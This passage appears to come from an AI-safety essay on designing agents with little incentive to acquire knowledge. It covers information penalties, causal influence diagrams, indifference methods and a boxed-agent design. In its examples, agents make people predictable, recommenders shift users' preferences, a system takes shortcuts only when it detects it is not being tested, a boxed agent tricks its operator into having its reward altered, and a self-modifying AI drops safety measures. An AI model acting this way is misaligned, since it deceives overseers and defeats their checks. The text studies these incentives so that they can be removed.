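Suppose the robot vacuum must find out each day whether its owners are home at noon, and λ is 50 per nat. If they are home half the time, finding out gives the vacuum 0.693 nats of information and a penalty of 34.7. If the vacuum makes so much noise at noon that they go out 95% of the time, the information falls to 0.199 nats and the penalty to 9.9. The vacuum would leave up to 24.7 square metres of floor dirty to get this lower penalty.

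A penalty on how certain the agent is creates the opposite incentive. Once its owners became predictable, the vacuum would be nearly sure they were out even if it never checked, which would add 24.7 to its penalty. It would therefore do better to make their comings and goings more erratic.

Researchers have trained agents with a penalty on information, though their aim was to make the agents robust. In *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), an agent loses λ of reward for each bit it takes from an observation, excluding bits it predicted from the previous step. It can raise its score by predicting better or by going where its predictions are accurate.

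Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in two simulated driving tasks that rewarded speed. Agents limited to few bits overtook fewer cars and kept a larger distance from the car in front, staying more than 30 metres back. An agent needed more bits when within 15 metres of another car. On a simulated walking robot limited to 0.3 bits per observation, their method scored 3,562. The best alternative scored 1,978, and simpler ways of penalizing information use scored about 530.

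Instead of choosing λ, Eysenbach and colleagues set the average number of bits and let the training adjust λ to meet it. They also prove that if the agent stops observing and relies on its own predictions, it loses at most

largest possible total reward × √(C / 2)

where C is the limit on information. This has the same form as Tuisov's limit on the value of a signal. They acknowledge that agents using few bits often earn less on the task, and think this is probably unavoidable.

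Predictability can be a surprise-minimizing agent's entire goal. In *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), an agent's reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability it gave to its new state, based on the states it had already seen in that episode. With no other reward, one agent learned to play Tetris without losing, because an orderly board is more predictable than one filling up. Others learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom and to brace a simulated humanoid at the edge of a cliff.

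These agents can also accept surprise now to avoid it later. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the doors changed position every episode. An agent with an added bonus for exploration searched for the doors, then stayed in a room the enemies couldn't enter. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter to escape changing weather.

A more recent method does not penalize information about the world. You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, argue that limiting how much information an agent uses about its state makes it perform worse. They instead penalize action sequences that are hard to predict even when the states are known. On simulated walking and running tasks, they report better performance and robustness than Robust Predictable Control. The method helps produce steady movement, but it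 gives an agent no incentive to avoid learning.

The unpredictable things in the driving and game experiments were cars, falling blocks and enemies, but for a household robot or a recommender system they include people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that a system rewarded for predicting its users can improve by predicting better or by changing who its users are. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) adds that systems trained for long-term results have an incentive to shift people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. A penalty on mutual information would give such systems another reason to make people predictable.

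Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating how people's preferences would change without the system and treating those changes as safe. A designer could adapt this by calculating the knowledge penalty from how unpredictable people would have been without the agent. The vacuum would then not reduce its penalty by driving its owners out. But the designer would need a model of what the owners would otherwise have done, and would have to prevent the vacuum from accessing it.

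## Making knowledge useless to the agent instead of expensive

A knowledge penalty leaves the agent's reason to learn in place and adds a stronger reason not to. A designer could instead change the agent's decision problem so that the knowledge has no value to it. The agent would then have no reason to look for a way around a penalty.

Yudkowsky makes the same argument about self-improvement in *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*. Almost any goal gives an advanced AI a reason to improve itself, so if its developers only block self-improvement, it will look for ways around the block. Yudkowsky wants developers to remove the incentive rather than rely on the block alone, though they can still keep the block as a backup. *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, advises developers to design an AI that would be safe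 with internet access, and then to cut off its access anyway.

### Reading the value of a fact from a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's situation as a graph, with nodes for the agent's decisions, the utilities it maximizes and other facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing affects another, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent observes that fact before deciding. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies these diagrams to the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

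Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use such graphs to work out what an agent has reason to observe. In their example, a system recommends how many calories someone should eat to become fitter. The right amount depends on the person's physical activity, which the system can't measure, so the step count it gets from a fitness tracker is useful. The system also sees an estimate of walking distance, but this adds nothing to the step count because it is calculated from the step count alone.

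Their test looks for an open path between a fact and a utility that the decision can affect. A path may follow arrows in either direction, and whether it is open depends on each node along the way:

- If the arrows run straight through a node, or both point away from it, the path is open unless the agent observes that node.
- If both arrows point into a node, the path is closed unless the agent observes that node or something it affects.

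The agent's own decision counts as observed, and the test doesn't apply to its consequences. The path from the walking estimate to fitness is closed because it runs through the step count, which the system already observes.

The encrypted venture illustrates the second rule. The key and the venture's state both affect the ciphertext. The key is useless to an agent that hasn't seen the ciphertext. Seeing the ciphertext opens the path between the key and the state and makes the key worth 3, so showing an agent one harmless fact can make another valuable.

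*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a single decision, no test using only the graph can do better than this one. A fact with no open path is worth nothing whatever the probabilities and payoffs, while a fact with an open path has positive value for some probabilities and payoffs, but not all. For example, the report from the consultant who is right 60% of the time has an open path to the agent's payoff but is worth nothing at a prior of 0.3.

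Unlike a penalty weight, a closed path works regardless of the stakes, the agent's prior or the available signals. But if a path remains open, the graph doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

### Cutting a path in the transit network

Suppose the transit planner must choose between a radial layout and a grid. In a simulation, the radial layout saves 12 minutes per journey and the grid saves 10. The inspectors will approve only one of them, and the planner thinks each is equally likely to be the one they favour. The value of knowing their taste depends on how the designer scores the planner:

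| What the planner's score depends on | Expected score without knowing their taste | Expected score knowing it | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, worth 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Minutes saved once the city builds the network | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Minutes saved in the simulation | 12 | 12 | 0 |

In the first row, the open path is taste → approval → score. Scoring the planner on real journeys leaves this path open, because the city builds only what the inspectors approve. Scoring it on the simulation cuts the path. The inspectors can still reject the design, and because the planner has no reason to cater to their taste, their approval is better evidence that the network is good.

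Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose a similar change for a system that recommends posts. Its designers would reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, rather than for real clicks. This is meant to remove the system's incentive to change the user's opinions. The system would still benefit from knowing those opinions, because they affect which posts the model expects the user to click.

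In the transit example, knowing the inspectors' taste could still help the planner in another way. If their taste reflects where people in the city travel, and the simulation uses the same travel patterns, it is a clue to which layout will score well. The designer can remove this advantage by giving the planner the travel data directly.

Supplying a substitute doesn't always keep a fact out of the agent's decisions, though. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high schools. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Adding an applicant's race wouldn't improve the predictions, because the predictor already has the school, yet the predictions still vary with race. Hiding the school would stop this, but the applicant's race would then become useful to the predictor. A fact can therefore have zero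 value either because it is irrelevant to the agent's decision or because the agent already has the relevant information from another source.

For agents that make several decisions, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, apply the test repeatedly. They delete an observation that can't help, then test the others again, because one deletion can make another observation useless. Suppose a vacuum decides at noon how much battery to use and in the evening which room to clean. In the evening it can see the hall light, which depends on whether its owners are home, but its score depends only on its two decisions. If its evening choice depends on the light, knowing at noon whether the owners are home could help it predict that choice. Once the designer deletes the light as useless to the evening choice, the noon observation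 becomes useless too. The method requires an agent that can choose each decision rule well without knowing the rules it followed earlier. Any agent that remembers its past observations and decisions can do this.

### Rewarding an agent as if a fact were settled

Some facts, such as whether a system is being tested, affect the score so directly that the designer can't make them useless by redrawing the diagram. Suppose honest work always scores 5, while a shortcut scores 8 in ordinary use and 0 in a test, where the testers catch it. If half of all tasks are tests, a system that can't tell which tasks are tests works honestly and scores 5. A system that can tell takes shortcuts only outside tests and averages 6.5, so recognizing tests is worth 1.5.

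Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a method that would make this knowledge worthless. They prove that if an agent's actions make no difference to its reward when some event occurs, it behaves as if that event were impossible. In their example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. People check only 1% of customers, so the robot gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. If its reward is constant whenever nobody checks, it acts as if someone always will, and gives wristbands only to customers it believes are adults.

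If the designer similarly gives a constant reward of 5 in ordinary use, the system expects 5 from honest work whether or not it can recognize tests. The method works only if the agent can't influence the event, so the system must not be able to affect which tasks are tests. One drawback is that if the system accidentally learns it isn't in a test, it has no reason to prefer honest work to a shortcut, because the reward is 5 either way.

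### Fewer acts and fewer decisions

A designer can also lower the value of information by limiting what the agent can do with it. If the agent can't enter the venture, information about the venture is worthless to it. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that taking acts away can't make every signal more valuable at every prior, unless it leaves the agent with in effect a new problem. But it can make some signals more valuable. Whitmeyer describes a doctor who can put an injured hand in a cast, prescribe gentle exercises, or do nothing. Weak evidence may be worthless to this doctor because the exercises remain the best choice. If the exercises aren't available and the doctor is undecided between the other two options, any evidence helps.

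An insured version of the venture has the same effect. Suppose the insured venture pays 6 in the good state and −4 in the bad one, and the agent can choose between the insured venture, the ordinary venture and the safe act.

| | Without the insured option | With the insured option |
|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.5: value of a report that is right 60% of the time | 1 | 0 |
| Prior 0.5: penalty weight that stops all learning | No finite weight | 12.2 |
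| Prior 0.4: value of the same report | 0 | 0.48 |
| Prior 0.4: penalty weight that stops all learning | 24.7 | No finite weight |

The insured option gives the undecided agent a clear favourite at a prior of 0.5, but it creates new ties at 0.4 and 0.6. It therefore helps only if the designer knows roughly what the agent believes.

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* shows that to be sure of lowering the value of information, a designer must remove a separate decision from the agent's problem. Adding such a decision can't lower that value. The paper also proves the converse. If every signal is worth at least as much in one problem as in another, at every prior, then the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with the payoffs added together.

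The proof uses the two value functions. A signal is worth at least as much in problem M as in problem L, for every signal and prior, exactly when V_M − V_L is convex. Any convex function of this kind is the highest of a set of straight lines, and each line can represent the expected utility of an act. The difference is therefore the value function of some third problem, N, and

V_M = V_L + V_N

For example, an agent that can enter the venture or bet against it has the same value function as one that makes two separate decisions, whether to enter and whether to bet against it. Taking away the bet removes the second decision, so no signal can become more valuable. At a prior of 0.3, the value of a perfect signal falls from 6 to 3. Halving the stakes can't make any signal more valuable either, because a venture with payoffs of ±10 is equivalent to two ventures with payoffs of ±5, and halving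 removes one of them. The insured option can't be separated, so adding or removing it gives no such guarantee. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) calls adding a separate decision "fusion" and adding options to an existing one "union".

A designer can also limit how long knowledge stays useful by giving the agent a goal that covers only its current episode, a limited period of time. Suppose a robot vacuum could clean one square metre in the time it takes to study its owners' habits, and that this knowledge would then let it clean an extra tenth of a square metre per day. A vacuum with an open-ended goal would make up the loss after ten days. A vacuum whose goal covers only today's cleaning would lose by studying, even without a penalty for learning, but it would still learn anything that helps enough today.

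### The boxed agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short-term goal with a sealed room. The agent runs on a computer in the room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, with no reward for any remaining steps. Since the agent maximizes only the current episode's reward, nothing it could cause outside would happen in time to raise that reward. The diagram therefore has no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to its reward.

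The diagram isn't enough to make the agent safe, because the agent acts on its own model of the world, which might contain the path missing from the diagram. For instance, the model might define reward as the number in the computer's memory and predict that the operator could be tricked into having someone alter that number later. Cohen and colleagues therefore give the agent a prior that favours models needing little memory during an episode. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as unchanging until the door opens.

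They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. They also prove that, as the penalty on memory becomes more severe, the probability that the agent eventually stops using models with the dangerous path approaches 1. These results require several assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting. This calls for so many hypotheses that no real computer could run the agent.
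- Any sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous path needs more memory during an episode than the true model. The evidence for this is indirect: among game-playing programs with above-median scores, those for larger environments used more memory.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The safety result applies only in the long run, and the argument about the agent's earlier behaviour is informal.

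The design removes the agent's incentive to affect the outside world, but not its incentive to learn about it. Facts about medicine would help it answer a medical question. The agent also hands control to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more that way. It would have no use for a stolen password that works only outside the room, but an understanding of the operator would be very valuable to it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid this problem by keeping the transit planner ignorant of its inspectors.

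### How a fact can regain its value

A diagram can show that a fact is worthless only for the decisions it includes. If the planner expects a one in ten chance that someone will later reward it for winning approval, as in the first row of the transit table, knowing the inspectors' taste is worth 0.5 to it now. A broad goal, such as improving the city's transport, has the same effect on a larger scale, because the planner could pursue that goal by persuading inspectors, raising money or preventing people from switching it off. The method therefore suits narrow tasks best.

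The diagram may also be wrong. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues warn that when an agent would benefit from a fact it can't observe, it may infer the fact from what it does see, or find a way to observe it that the diagram leaves out, as a poker player does by peeking at an opponent's cards. Their method also assumes a perfectly rational agent. A system that came to value something other than its score, like Salib's metal-bending machine, would need a different diagram.

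Even if the diagram is right, an agent with no use for a fact has no reason to avoid learning it. The planner might learn the inspectors' taste from a file of past designs that it was reading for other reasons, and it would have no incentive to forget. A small action penalty would deter it from looking deliberately, since looking would bring no benefit, and filtering its data would reduce what it learned by accident. But Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* warns that an AI indifferent to a safety measure in its own code would tend to leave it out when rewriting that code. An agent that can modify itself would therefore need a positive reason to keep these safeguards.
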